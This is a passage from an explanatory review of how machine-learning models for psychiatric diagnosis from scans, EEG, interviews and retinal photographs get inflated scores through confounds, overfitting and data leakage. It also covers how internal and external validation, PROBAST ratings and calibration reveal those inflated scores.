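| Alberta, personal data only | 62.5% |
| Johns Hopkins, best entry using scans | 60.5% |
| Answering "healthy" every time | 55.0% |
| Average of all entries | 49.8% |

The top two entries differed by about four participants, too few to show that personal data beat scans. The organisers wrote that the teams had improved on chance "by a healthy margin", but they took chance to be between 33% and 39%, the score from picking diagnoses at random. Answering "healthy" every time would have beaten the average entry. The fourth-placed team got 55%, the same score as that strategy, as its members acknowledge in *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD*.

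The Johns Hopkins model correctly classified 94% of the healthy participants but only 21% of those with ADHD, for a balanced accuracy of 57.5%. *Automated diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactive disorder using magnetic resonance imaging* explains that the scoring rules favoured methods that recognised healthy children well, and concludes that the scans added little diagnostic benefit.

Personal data helped predict ADHD because recruitment had created or exaggerated differences between the groups. In the training data, 79% of participants with ADHD were male and their average IQ was 106, compared with 53% and 114 for healthy participants. Diagnosis also varied by centre. Among the 668 training participants with good scans, all 66 from Pittsburgh and all 40 from Washington University in St. Louis were healthy. A model could therefore learn to label anyone from Pittsburgh healthy, but four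 of the nine Pittsburgh participants in the later test had ADHD. The teams' average accuracy was 54.1% for centres that had supplied training data and 40.2% for centres that had not.

The neuroscientist Russ Poldrack warned that if sex and IQ predict the diagnosis, and scans reflect sex and IQ, then a successful scan model may be detecting sex and IQ. Both the organisers and the Alberta team repeat this warning, and the Alberta team's results are consistent with it. When they asked only whether a participant had ADHD, their best scan model reached 70.7% accuracy in internal tests, compared with 64.2% for always answering "healthy" and 75.0% for personal data. The scan model's 6.5-point gain could come entirely from personal characteristics such as sex and IQ.

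These results do not rule out brain differences in ADHD. Brown and colleagues found significant average differences between the two groups in a brain network that is active at rest, but the groups' values overlapped heavily. Researchers still test new models on these data, including some published in 2026.

### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ) contains interviews with 189 people from the Los Angeles area, some of them US military veterans. An animated character called Ellie appeared to conduct each interview, while a hidden person chose Ellie's lines from 191 fixed prompts. Each participant's label comes from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Several research groups found that models did better when given Ellie's lines as well as the participant's answers, and argued that the questions supplied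 useful context.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this explanation by training models on Ellie's lines alone. They used the Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network, which links words to the interviews they appear in and gives every word a score. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of flagged people who have the condition, and averaged it over the depressed and non-depressed groups. The graph network scored 0.88 on Ellie's lines and 0.85 on the participants'. The Longformer scored 0.84 on Ellie's lines and 0.72 on the participants'.

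The word scores showed how this was possible. Ellie would ask whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression. If the answer was yes, the hidden operator usually went on to ask questions such as whether the person still went to therapy and why they had stopped. The model had learned to identify the people who said yes from the operator's follow-up questions. Most of the useful words were in the second half of the interview, and the Longformer did as well on that half as on the whole, but its F1 fell to 0.60 on the first half. The people it identified this way did report a past diagnosis, but a clinic has little use for a tool that finds people who already say they have one.

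In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, the same group (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) looked for the problem in two other sets of interviews. One was E-DAIC, a larger collection in which Ellie ran automatically. The other was ANDROIDS, an Italian collection with 64 depressed and 52 healthy people. The ANDROIDS researchers had matched the two groups on sex, age and education, used clinicians' diagnoses as labels, and told the interviewers to say as little as possible. The table gives F1 for two of the collections.

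| Interviews and model | Interviewer's words only | Participant's words only |
|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, graph network | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| ANDROIDS, Longformer | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set (35 people), graph network | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| DAIC-WOZ development set (35 people), Longformer | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set (47 people), graph network | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| DAIC-WOZ test set (47 people), Longformer | 0.53 | 0.68 |

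Matching did not prevent the ANDROIDS result. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and the past week. If the interviewers knew or guessed who was depressed, they may have asked these questions differently, although the study does not establish this.

The DAIC-WOZ results are weaker than they first appeared. The researchers had chosen their settings to suit the 35 people in the development set, and three of the four scores fell sharply on the 47 people in the test set. Only the score of the Longformer trained on the participant's words fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.68. The Longformer's score on Ellie's lines was 0.84 in the 2024 study and 0.73 in the 2026 study, on the same 35 people. Only 12 of them were depressed, so a few changed predictions can move the score that far. The interviewer transcripts for E-DAIC and ANDROIDS came from speech-recognition software. In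 one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that such software tends to insert into silence, so some of the signal in those collections may come from pauses or sound quality. The evidence that models can exploit an interviewer's lines is solid, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Retinal photographs and autism

*Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, December 2023) describes neural networks trained to identify autism from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The researchers photographed the retinas of 479 autistic children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul. For comparison, they used existing photographs of 479 typically developing children from the hospital's eye department. The groups were matched on age and sex, with an average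 age of 7.8 years and 82% boys in each. The researchers trained the networks on 85% of the participants, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Average AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all 1.00, a perfect score.

Matching on age and sex could not remove the differences in how the photographs were taken. The team photographed the autistic children between April and October 2022, while the comparison photographs dated from December 2007 to February 2023, a period in which a hospital might well change its cameras or software. Most of the comparison photographs also had panels showing the child's age, sex and examination date, so the researchers cropped the top and bottom of every image. This would not remove any differences in colour, sharpness or file compression.

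Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024) pointed out that the researchers reported photographing the autistic children in a dedicated room, "designed to be warm and welcoming", and the others in an ordinary eye examination room. It also argued that perfect agreement was implausible because clinicians miss some autistic people, so a model that really detected autism should have flagged at least one child in the comparison group.

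This second argument is suggestive but not decisive. The kappa for autism in the DSM-5 field trials implies a ceiling of about 92%, but that figure comes from patients at psychiatric clinics, and clinicians would disagree less about obviously autistic children and children with no known difficulties. The use of two rooms also doesn't prove that the networks relied on the difference between them.

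The study's results on severity are better evidence. The researchers also trained networks to separate severe from milder autism, using only autistic children, all photographed in 2022. The AUC fell to 0.74 using a specialist's rating of severity, and to 0.44, no better than guessing, using a questionnaire usually completed by a caregiver. The drop could be because severity is harder to judge than diagnosis and the samples were smaller, but a shortcut in the photographs would also produce it.

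Kim and colleagues also erased the least important parts of each photograph. The remaining 10%, which contained the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), was enough for an AUC of 1.00. They took this as a sign that the disc differs in autism. A difference between cameras would also be visible in any small patch, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

The paper already accepts that one hospital's data may not generalise, but argues that using a single hospital controlled the variation between photography settings. That would be a good defence if both groups had gone through the same procedure. The paper also acknowledges that the study excluded many common coexisting conditions, did not fully control for medication, and did not test whether the networks could tell autism from other disorders.

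### Checks that reveal a shortcut

One easy test a reviewer can ask for is to train a second model to predict the hospital, scanner or recording room from the same inputs. If it succeeds and the proportion of participants who are patients varies between hospitals, the diagnostic model could be using the hospital as a clue. Success is not a problem by itself if every hospital has the same mix of patients and healthy people.

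Another is to train a model on the confounds alone, as the Alberta team did. A study of brain scans can report how accurately age, sex, site and head movement predict the diagnosis, then show how much the scans add. A reviewer should distrust a paper that compares its model only with chance, and chance should mean the accuracy of always giving the most common diagnosis.

Matching helps only with the characteristics that researchers match on. Both ANDROIDS and the retinal study had well-matched groups. Matching can also cause problems. ADHD may itself lower a child's IQ score, so choosing patients and volunteers with equal IQs could remove part of what the model should detect, and would leave a group of patients unlike those in a clinic.

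Often the most revealing test is to run the model on parts of the input that should contain no information about the disorder. These could be a patch far from the optic disc or the dark border in a retinal photograph, the silence between sentences in a speech recording, or the interviewer's lines in an interview. A high score on such material shows that the data contain a shortcut, although it does not prove that the full model relies on it. A low score rules out only the shortcut tested. The most direct remedy for the retinal study would be to photograph new children from both groups in the same room, with the same camera, in random order.

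### Correcting for differences between scanners

When researchers already have scans from many hospitals, they often try to remove the differences afterwards, which they call harmonisation. A popular method, ComBat, came from genetics. For each measurement, it estimates how far a scanner shifts the values and how much it spreads them out, after allowing for age, sex and other known characteristics. The corrected value is

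corrected = (measured − expected − scanner's shift) / scanner's spread + expected

where "expected" is the value predicted from the person's characteristics. If a scanner has few patients, its estimates are unreliable, so ComBat pulls them towards the scanner's average effect across many measurements.

The correction can erase real signal when hospitals have different proportions of patients. Suppose a disorder raises some measurement by 10 units, and two identical scanners each scan 100 people. Hospital A has 80 patients and 20 healthy people, and hospital B has 20 patients and 80 healthy people. The hospitals' averages will differ by 6 units because of the disorder alone. If researchers subtract each hospital's average, they treat those 6 units as a scanner effect, and the overall difference between patients and healthy people shrinks from 10 units to 6.4. If hospital A had only patients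 and hospital B only healthy people, the difference would disappear.

Researchers can protect the signal by including the diagnosis among the known characteristics, but then the correction for a test patient depends on the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict. Even without diagnoses, fitting a correction to everybody at once lets the test patients' data influence the training data. Researchers avoid this by fitting the correction to the training patients only and applying it unchanged to the test patients. They still need to estimate the shift for a scanner that was not in the training data, for example by scanning the same volunteers on every machine or by first collecting a small sample at the new hospital.

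Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* that using a single correction for age or head movement across hospitals can also leave bias behind. For example, if the connection between two brain regions strengthens by 0.02 a year at one hospital and does not change with age at another, a shared correction might remove 0.01 a year from everyone. If patients at the first hospital are on average three years older than the healthy people there, a difference of 0.03 unrelated to illness remains. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effects of age and head movement separately at each training hospital, and for a new hospital they use a weighted average that favours hospitals whose estimates agree. They accept that some bias remains at the new hospital.

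### Why small studies often score higher

Before the ADHD-200 competition, twelve studies had used fMRI to diagnose psychiatric disorders, including ADHD. Brown and colleagues found that these studies had a median of 39 participants and a median accuracy of 86%. One reached 85% for ADHD with nine patients and eleven healthy children. The competition used data from 973 participants, and its best entry reached 62.5%. Most of the earlier studies had the easier task of separating two groups rather than three, but even with two groups, the Alberta team's best scan-based model reached only 70.7%.

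Small studies can be more uniform, because a team that needs only 20 people can choose them to be similar in age, background and treatment, and scan them all on one machine. Larger studies combine patients from several hospitals, which may diagnose differently and, as the previous section described, group different illnesses under one name. In *A Federated Learning Framework for Handling Subtype Confounding and Heterogeneity*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty of working with such varied data to mixed subtypes of depression. They built a system that combines models from different hospitals according to how closely a new patient resembles each hospital's data. Its average accuracy was 74% on data from more than 1,300 patients and 1,100 healthy people.

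Uniformity is probably not the whole explanation. When Brown and colleagues trained and tested models within single ADHD-200 centres, the models did no better on average than with all the centres together, although one centre had 216 participants. The researchers suggest that even one centre's patients varied a good deal.

Chance affects measured accuracy more in small studies. If a model's true accuracy is 65%, a test on 39 people will usually give a result between 50% and 80%, and a test on 668 people between 61% and 69%. A little under one in ten of the small studies would score above 75%, and essentially none of the large ones. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish high scores, published small studies will look better than large ones even when the models are equally good. Trying many models and reporting the best one adds to the effect.

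## Testing within the study without inflating the score

Two teams can test the same model on the same patients and report very different scores, depending on how they split the patients into training and test groups.

### Overfitting

A model with enough parameters can fit its training patients perfectly without learning anything about the disorder. Brain scans provide enough values per person to make this easy. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely the activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together, which gives 268 × 267 / 2 = 35,778 values per person. Suppose a researcher assigned diagnoses to 100 people by tossing a coin. An ordinary regression on all those values could find weights that reproduce all 100 diagnoses,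 but it would be right only half the time about anyone else. A LASSO's penalty makes such a perfect fit less likely but does not rule it out.

A rough guide to the danger is "events per variable", the number of people with the disorder divided by the number of inputs the researchers considered. Inputs they tried and dropped also count, because each was another chance to find a coincidence. A study of 100 depressed patients and 200 healthy people that starts with 40 inputs has 2.5 events per variable, even if the final model uses only five of them.

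*Clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (Meehan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 308 models that predict the presence, onset or course of a disorder or the response to treatment. A common rule of thumb is at least 10 events per variable, and some statisticians now recommend 20. Among the 238 models with enough information to calculate this ratio, the median was about 4, and only 27% reached 10.

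### Cross-validation step by step

Setting aside one group of test patients makes poor use of a small sample. If researchers hold back 20 of 100 patients, the score rests on those 20 and on the luck of the draw. Cross-validation tests the method on everyone:

1. Shuffle the 100 patients and divide them into five groups of 20, called folds, with the same share of ill people in each.
2. Fit the model to the 80 patients in the first four folds and use it to classify the 20 in the fifth.
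3. Start again from scratch with a different fold held back, until each fold has been the test set once.
4. Compare all 100 predictions with the labels.

Each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that patient's data. Researchers usually discard the five models and fit a final one to all 100 patients, so the score describes their method of building models more directly than the model a clinic would use. A different shuffle gives a different score, so Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend at least 100 shuffles. In Meehan and colleagues' review, 84 of the 233 models that had some internal test relied on a single random split.

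Cross-validation estimates how well the method would perform on more people recruited in the same way. A confound that runs through the whole study, such as scanning patients and controls on different machines, raises the score in every fold. Even a score that isn't inflated may not hold for other patients, as Chekroud and colleagues found with models that predict response to schizophrenia treatment.

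### Why tuning needs its own loop

Many methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as the LASSO's λ. A researcher could run cross-validation for 20 values of λ and report the best score. But each score depends partly on luck, and the highest is likely to be one of the luckier ones. The test patients have also influenced the choice of model, so they no longer provide an independent test of it.

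Nested cross-validation chooses λ using only the training patients. The researchers set aside one fold of 20 patients and divide the other 80 into five inner folds of 16. For each value of λ, they fit the model to 64 patients and score it on the other 16, repeat this for each inner fold, and average the five scores. They refit the model to all 80 patients with the best λ, and only then test it on the 20 they set aside. They repeat the whole procedure for the other four outer folds, each of which may have a different best λ.

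The same rule applies to any other choice that depends on the labels, including which inputs to keep, which algorithm to use and when to stop training a neural network. In Meehan and colleagues' review, only 25 of 110 cross-validated models met this standard, either by making these choices inside the loop or by fixing the inputs in advance.

Nesting takes more computing, in this example 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 inner fits and five outer ones, but it is rarely impractical. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran a nested test of neural networks for autism across 17 hospitals and research centres in about an hour on one graphics processor (*A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*).

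### Choosing inputs on all the patients

Poor tuning is one example of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured the effects of several kinds of leakage by adding each one separately to a leakage-free analysis of brain scans from children and young people. They predicted each person's age, score on a reasoning test and score for attention problems on a behaviour checklist. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in one of their four datasets, which had about 400 to 600 participants. A correlation of 0 means the predictions were useless, and 1 means they were perfect.

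| Leak added | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Inputs chosen using all participants | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| A fifth of participants duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Confounds removed using all participants | −0.05 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Choosing inputs on all participants inflated the score most. In a study of depression, this would mean comparing patients with healthy people on all 35,778 connections, keeping the 5% that differ most, and then starting cross-validation. Some connections differ by chance in this group of people, including those later used for testing. The model therefore seems to work on the test patients even if the connections have nothing to do with depression. The correct method is to choose the connections again within each training set.

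Leakage inflates scores most when the data hold little information about what is being predicted. The scans held almost no information about attention problems, yet the leak produced a correlation that many researchers would publish. In this respect, psychiatric disorders tend to be more like attention problems than age. The leak inflated scores least in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 children, because a choice based on thousands of people changes little when a few hundred are left out.

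This kind of leak led to a well-known retraction. Just and colleagues reported in 2017 that a model could identify young people with suicidal thoughts with 91% accuracy from their fMRI responses to words. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania spent a month trying to reproduce the result and at first assumed that the mistake was his own. He wrote to the team in April 2020, and he and Verstynen published a critique, *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, in 2023. Rosenblatt and colleagues report that the model had no predictive power once the leak was removed.

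The original team confirmed the flaw while revising its reply to the critics and retracted the paper in 2023. Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023) reports that the work had led to a $3.8 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health. The critics could find the error because Just and colleagues had shared their code and data.

### One person on both sides of the split

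Studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, often cut a recording of several minutes into pieces a few seconds long to get more training examples. If researchers then divide the pieces at random into training and test sets, pieces from the same person end up in both. Each person's EEG has stable peculiarities, so a model can learn to match those peculiarities to that person's diagnosis.

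Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained and tested a published neural network on recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The network's accuracy was 99.8% when they shuffled two-second pieces of the recordings between the training and test sets, but 53.0% (95% interval 43% to 65%) when they kept all of a person's pieces in the same set.

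Two recent studies repeated the comparison on EEG from the same 121 children, 61 of whom had ADHD. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) tested six models, including a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups.

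| Study and model | Pieces shuffled | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Aggul, random forest (balanced accuracy) | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, support vector machine (accuracy) | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, small neural network (accuracy) | 75.2% | 72.7% |

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that networks working directly on the raw signal resist this leak. Their evidence is thin, because the network that Brookshire and colleagues tested also used the raw signal and scored almost 100% through leakage. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's small network may have been poor at memorising individual children. Still, the results consistently show that the score for separating these children with ADHD from healthy ones is far below 90% without leakage.

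Brookshire and colleagues also checked 63 published studies that applied neural networks to EEG. Only 17 had clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set, including eight of the 25 studies of depression, ADHD and schizophrenia. The survey may overstate the problem, since it counted a paper as leaky if it cut recordings into segments and did not mention separating the data by person. The same mistake can happen when a study uses several voice recordings, scans or weeks of phone data from one person.

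### Relatives and corrections

A study of autism may recruit several siblings from one family. Brain structure is partly inherited, so a model can do better on a child whose sister was in the training set. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' main analyses, splitting families between the training and test sets made almost no difference, but most participants had no relatives in the data. When they used only twins (563 pairs), splitting the pairs raised the correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. The effect would probably be larger in a study of families with several affected members. Researchers can avoid it by keeping each family in one fold.

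Correcting for a confound such as age before splitting the data leaks information, just as correcting for scanners on everybody at once does. In the brain-scan experiment, this mistake lowered the scores, possibly because the correction makes the remaining link with age exactly zero across the whole sample. If a slight positive link remains by chance in the training group, the test group must have a negative one, so the model learns a pattern that is reversed in the test.

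Fitting the correction for scanner differences on all participants, including those in the test set, changed the correlations by no more than 0.01. Rosenblatt and colleagues expect a much larger effect when one hospital scanned the patients and another scanned the healthy people. In the autism study by Ubaida and colleagues, the leak raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 for some models and did not change it for others.

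That study also shows how leaks add up. Ubaida and colleagues audited an autism pipeline with a reported balanced accuracy of 99.9%. Two of its three data sources were questionnaires whose label was just a cut-off on the total score, and removing them lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points. Accuracy fell another 8 points when the researchers replaced outputs that the code had generated from the labels and stopped using the test hospital's data to choose the network. They then switched to the best remaining system, which regained 9 points, and corrected for scanner differences without using the test hospital's data. The final balanced accuracy was 63.2%.

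### How uncertain a small test is

Chance affects a small test even when nothing leaks. If a model classifies 40 of 50 new patients correctly, its accuracy in the test is 80%. A standard formula for the 95% interval around that figure, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n the number of patients and z = 1.96. For 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The lower end would be disappointing for most purposes, while the upper end would be impressive. With 400 correct out of 500, the interval narrows to between 76% and 83%.

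Sensitivity and specificity are even less certain, because each uses only part of the sample. If 25 of the 50 patients have the disorder and the model flags 20 of those 25, the confidence interval for sensitivity is 61% to 91%.

The n in the formula must be the number of people. Aggul had 15,014 pieces of EEG from the 121 children, but the interval for the best network's balanced accuracy ran from 66% to 80%. Small samples are common. *Methodological and Quality Flaws in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Tornero-Costa, Martinez-Millana and colleagues, 2023) examined 153 uses of AI in clinical studies of mental health. Researchers trained the model on 150 people or fewer in 37% of them, and considered whether the sample was large enough in only 8%.

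### Trying many pipelines

A pipeline is the full sequence of steps from raw data to diagnosis, and each step involves choices, so a team can try many pipelines. Suppose it tries 20 that are no better than a coin toss on the same 50 test patients. If the results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one pipeline reached 60% accuracy, and the best pipeline's accuracy would average about 63%. With 100 pipelines, that average would rise to about 68%. Real pipelines share data and steps, so their results are not independent and the inflation is usually smaller.

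Dukart and colleagues (2021) illustrated the problem with the code and data from the retracted suicide study. They listed settings that the original team had fixed in advance, and warned that anyone who tries several versions and reports only the best is overfitting, even if each version is cross-validated. Comparing algorithms outside the inner loop has the same effect. In Meehan and colleagues' review, developers had chosen 64 of the 308 models by comparing several methods on their data.

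Nested cross-validation solves this only for choices that the computer makes inside the loop. If a researcher sees a disappointing final score, changes how the scans are cleaned and runs everything again, the test patients' data have influenced the choice of method. The safest protection is to set some patients aside, publish the analysis plan, and then test the model on those patients only once. Reporting the results of every pipeline also helps, but neither measure corrects for journals' preference for high scores.

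### How reviewers have graded the field

Several reviews have counted how often researchers follow these rules and how often they do external validation, which means testing the unchanged model on patients from elsewhere. Their figures seem to conflict because the reviews counted different things.

| Review | What it counted | Externally validated | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | 584 modelling studies, of which 89 passed its filter | 27 studies: 4.6% of 584, or 30% of 89 | 94.3% of the 89 |
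| Meehan and colleagues | 308 models from 228 studies | 62 models: 20.1% | 94.5% |
| Tornero-Costa and colleagues | 153 uses of AI in clinical studies | 21 uses: 13.7% | no single figure |

Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues (2020), in *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, started with 584 studies that had built a prediction model. They kept only those with a proper internal or external test, plus one plan for putting a model into practice. The 30% was therefore calculated after they had removed most of the weaker studies, and 4.6% is the better guide to the literature they searched. Meehan and colleagues counted models instead of studies, and included tests published in later papers. They also left out models based mainly on brain scans or genes.

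In both reviews, only about a fifth of the models were diagnostic. *Evaluation of Risk of Bias in Neuroimaging-Based Artificial Intelligence Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looked specifically at psychiatric diagnosis from brain scans. It covered 555 models from 517 studies and rated 83% of the models at high risk of bias. More than 99% handled the complexities of their data inadequately, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

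More recent reviews give little sign that psychiatry has solved the problem. *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches* (2026), a review of treatment models, found independent validation in 2 of 35 studies. The July 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes external validation of diagnostic models as rare.

External validation looks more common in imaging research outside psychiatry. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, found it in 76% of 91 studies relevant to neurosurgery. But their search required terms such as "external validation", "bias" or "data leakage", which favours careful studies.

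### What "high risk of bias" means

Most of these ratings come from PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models. Reviewers answer 20 questions in four groups, as summarised in *Meta-analysis of AI posture recognition for work-related musculoskeletal disorders prevention*, a review from another field that used it:

- Participants (2 questions): whether the data came from a suitable source and the researchers included the right people.
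- Predictors (3): whether they measured the inputs in the same way for everyone, without knowing the diagnosis, and whether a clinic would have those inputs in time.
- Outcome (6): whether they made the diagnosis by a suitable, consistent method that did not rely on the model's inputs.
- Analysis (9): whether they had enough patients, dealt properly with missing data, allowed for overfitting and checked calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match how often the disorder occurs.

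A single "no" or "probably no" puts that group of questions at high risk, and one high-risk group puts the whole study at high risk. A high rating means the methods could have distorted the score, usually upwards, but it does not measure the distortion or show that the model fails. A study with 90 patients and a clean nested test might be rated high risk for its size alone, although its score could be about right.

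Meehan and colleagues accept that this scoring may make the literature look worse than it is, and that some rules suit ordinary regression better than newer methods. Ratings can depend heavily on the rules. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* rated 259 of 264 studies at high risk, but it counted the lack of an external test as a failing, so the rating does not separate flawed analysis from missing evidence. A rating that nearly every study receives also does not help readers choose between them. Readers learn more from the answers to individual questions, such as whether feature selection took place inside the training folds.

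The newer version, PROBAST+AI, has separate parts for how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it. This matters because a poorly built model can still pass a careful later test. The bipolar review used it and rated most studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small samples, weak analysis and a lack of external validation.

A study with a favourable rating may still have leakage, because reviewers usually judge the written description without running the code. Sulaimanov and colleagues rated the risk of leakage as low in 93% of the studies they reviewed but warned that they could have missed subtle leaks. In the suicide study, Kording worked through the code for a month before he suspected a problem with the method.

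## Testing at new hospitals and on different patients

Even without data leakage, cross-validation doesn't show how well a model will perform on patients from another hospital, country or period. That requires external validation.

### What each kind of test can show

External tests vary in how different the new patients are from those used to develop the model. The table draws on *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024).

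| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospital | The model still works after staff, forms and patients have changed | Every other hospital |
| Patients at another hospital | The model does not depend on one hospital's equipment or habits | Other health systems and languages |
| Patients in another country | The model works despite a different language and different routes into care | Settings unlike either country |
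| Leaving out one site at a time | How much accuracy varies among the study's own sites | Sites outside the study |

In leave-one-site-out testing, researchers with data from, say, six hospitals fit a model on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat until they have tested on all six. The spread of the six scores matters as much as their average. Each score comes from a slightly different model, though. Hospitals in the same study have also usually agreed on the same forms and entry criteria, which makes this test easier than testing the model at an outside clinic.

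Collins and colleagues prefer this method to holding out one hospital's data while building the model, which leaves fewer patients to learn from and gives only one result. They want developers to use all their data and later studies to test the finished model on new patients of the kind it is meant for. They also object to calling a randomly held-out part of a dataset "independent", since it comes from the same source as the rest.

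If a model fails on new patients who closely resemble those used to develop it, its developers probably overfitted it, but a model that fails on very different patients may still be useful where it was built. A hospital that develops a tool only for its own patients mainly needs to test it on later patients.

One good external result is not enough to show that a model works in general. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a single test covers only one place, one period and one group of patients. The article also criticises two common criteria for success: that the new AUC exceeds a fixed target such as 0.7, and that its confidence interval includes the original AUC. Small tests meet the second criterion more easily, because the interval from a test on 40 people is wide enough to include almost any earlier AUC.

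### Rules for a fair test

Researchers should freeze the model before they see the new data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes external validation as applying the model as originally specified, without refitting it. Researchers should also freeze the steps before the model, such as how to fill in missing answers, and the cut-off applied to its output.

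A cut-off chosen at one hospital may work poorly at another, even if the model ranks people equally well at both. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% at the hospital where it was developed, with a cut-off of 0.5. If everyone's scores run lower at a new hospital, the same cut-off might give a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 94%. Lowering the cut-off could restore both to 80%, but finding the right value would require knowing who at the new hospital is ill, which a clinic that has just installed the tool would not know. The AUC would be the same at both hospitals, so it would not reveal the problem.

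The test also needs enough people with the disorder, however many people it includes in total. In a general practice where 2% of patients have a disorder, a test on 1,000 patients would include about 20 who have it. If the model flags 16 of the 20, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. If it flags 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%, but finding those 100 would take about 5,000 patients. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the disorder and 100 without it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found it more reliable to simulate many tests of a given size and see how much the results vary.

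Researchers should report calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, as well as AUC. Two numbers summarise calibration. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the share of people who turned out to have the condition. The calibration slope is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low, which is typical of overfitting.

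Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Its developers fitted it to 2,188 patients, and Riley and colleagues tested it on 38,642 others. The AUC was 0.81 and the average predicted risk was almost exactly right, but the calibration slope was 0.72. Predictions up to about 15% were accurate, but those above 20% were too high. A doctor who acted only on high predicted risks would have relied on the model's least accurate predictions.

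Researchers can show how well predicted risks match observed frequencies with a calibration curve, which plots one against the other. Many papers plot only a few points, each an average for a group of patients. Riley and colleagues warn that researchers can hide poor calibration by changing the number of groups, and recommend a smooth curve drawn from every patient's data.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

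The best-known external test in psychiatry is of models that predict how patients respond to treatment. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which patients in a drug trial would be in remission after four weeks. Every patient already had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, so the results do not show how accurately any model diagnoses it, but they do show how much an internal test can overestimate a model's accuracy on new patients.

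The researchers used five trials comparing antipsychotics with placebo, which the drug company Janssen funded between 2004 and about 2010. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two adults with chronic schizophrenia, one older adults and one teenagers. Of 1,962 patients at 194 sites on four continents, 1,513 had symptom scores at the start and at four weeks. The team registered its plan in 2016, before it had access to the data.

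The researchers had 217 predictors for each patient, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood tests and whether the patient received the drug or the placebo. They fitted an elastic net, a penalised regression closely related to the LASSO, and tested it in four ways. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Test | Average | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used for fitting | 72% | 66% to 77% | 5 of 5 |
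| Cross-validation within one trial | 60% | 56% to 67% | 3 of 5 |
| Fitted on one trial, tested on another | 54% | 48% to 61% | 3 of 20 |
| Fitted on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 50% to 58% | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 72% to 60% is ordinary overfitting. Cross-validation could not detect the further drop to 54%. The 60% may be slightly high, because the researchers chose the penalties with the same cross-validation that produced the score. They found the same pattern with three other definitions of improvement and with a random forest.

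Pooling four trials did not help, which is surprising because a model trained on varied patients ought to depend less on the peculiarities of one trial. Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations:

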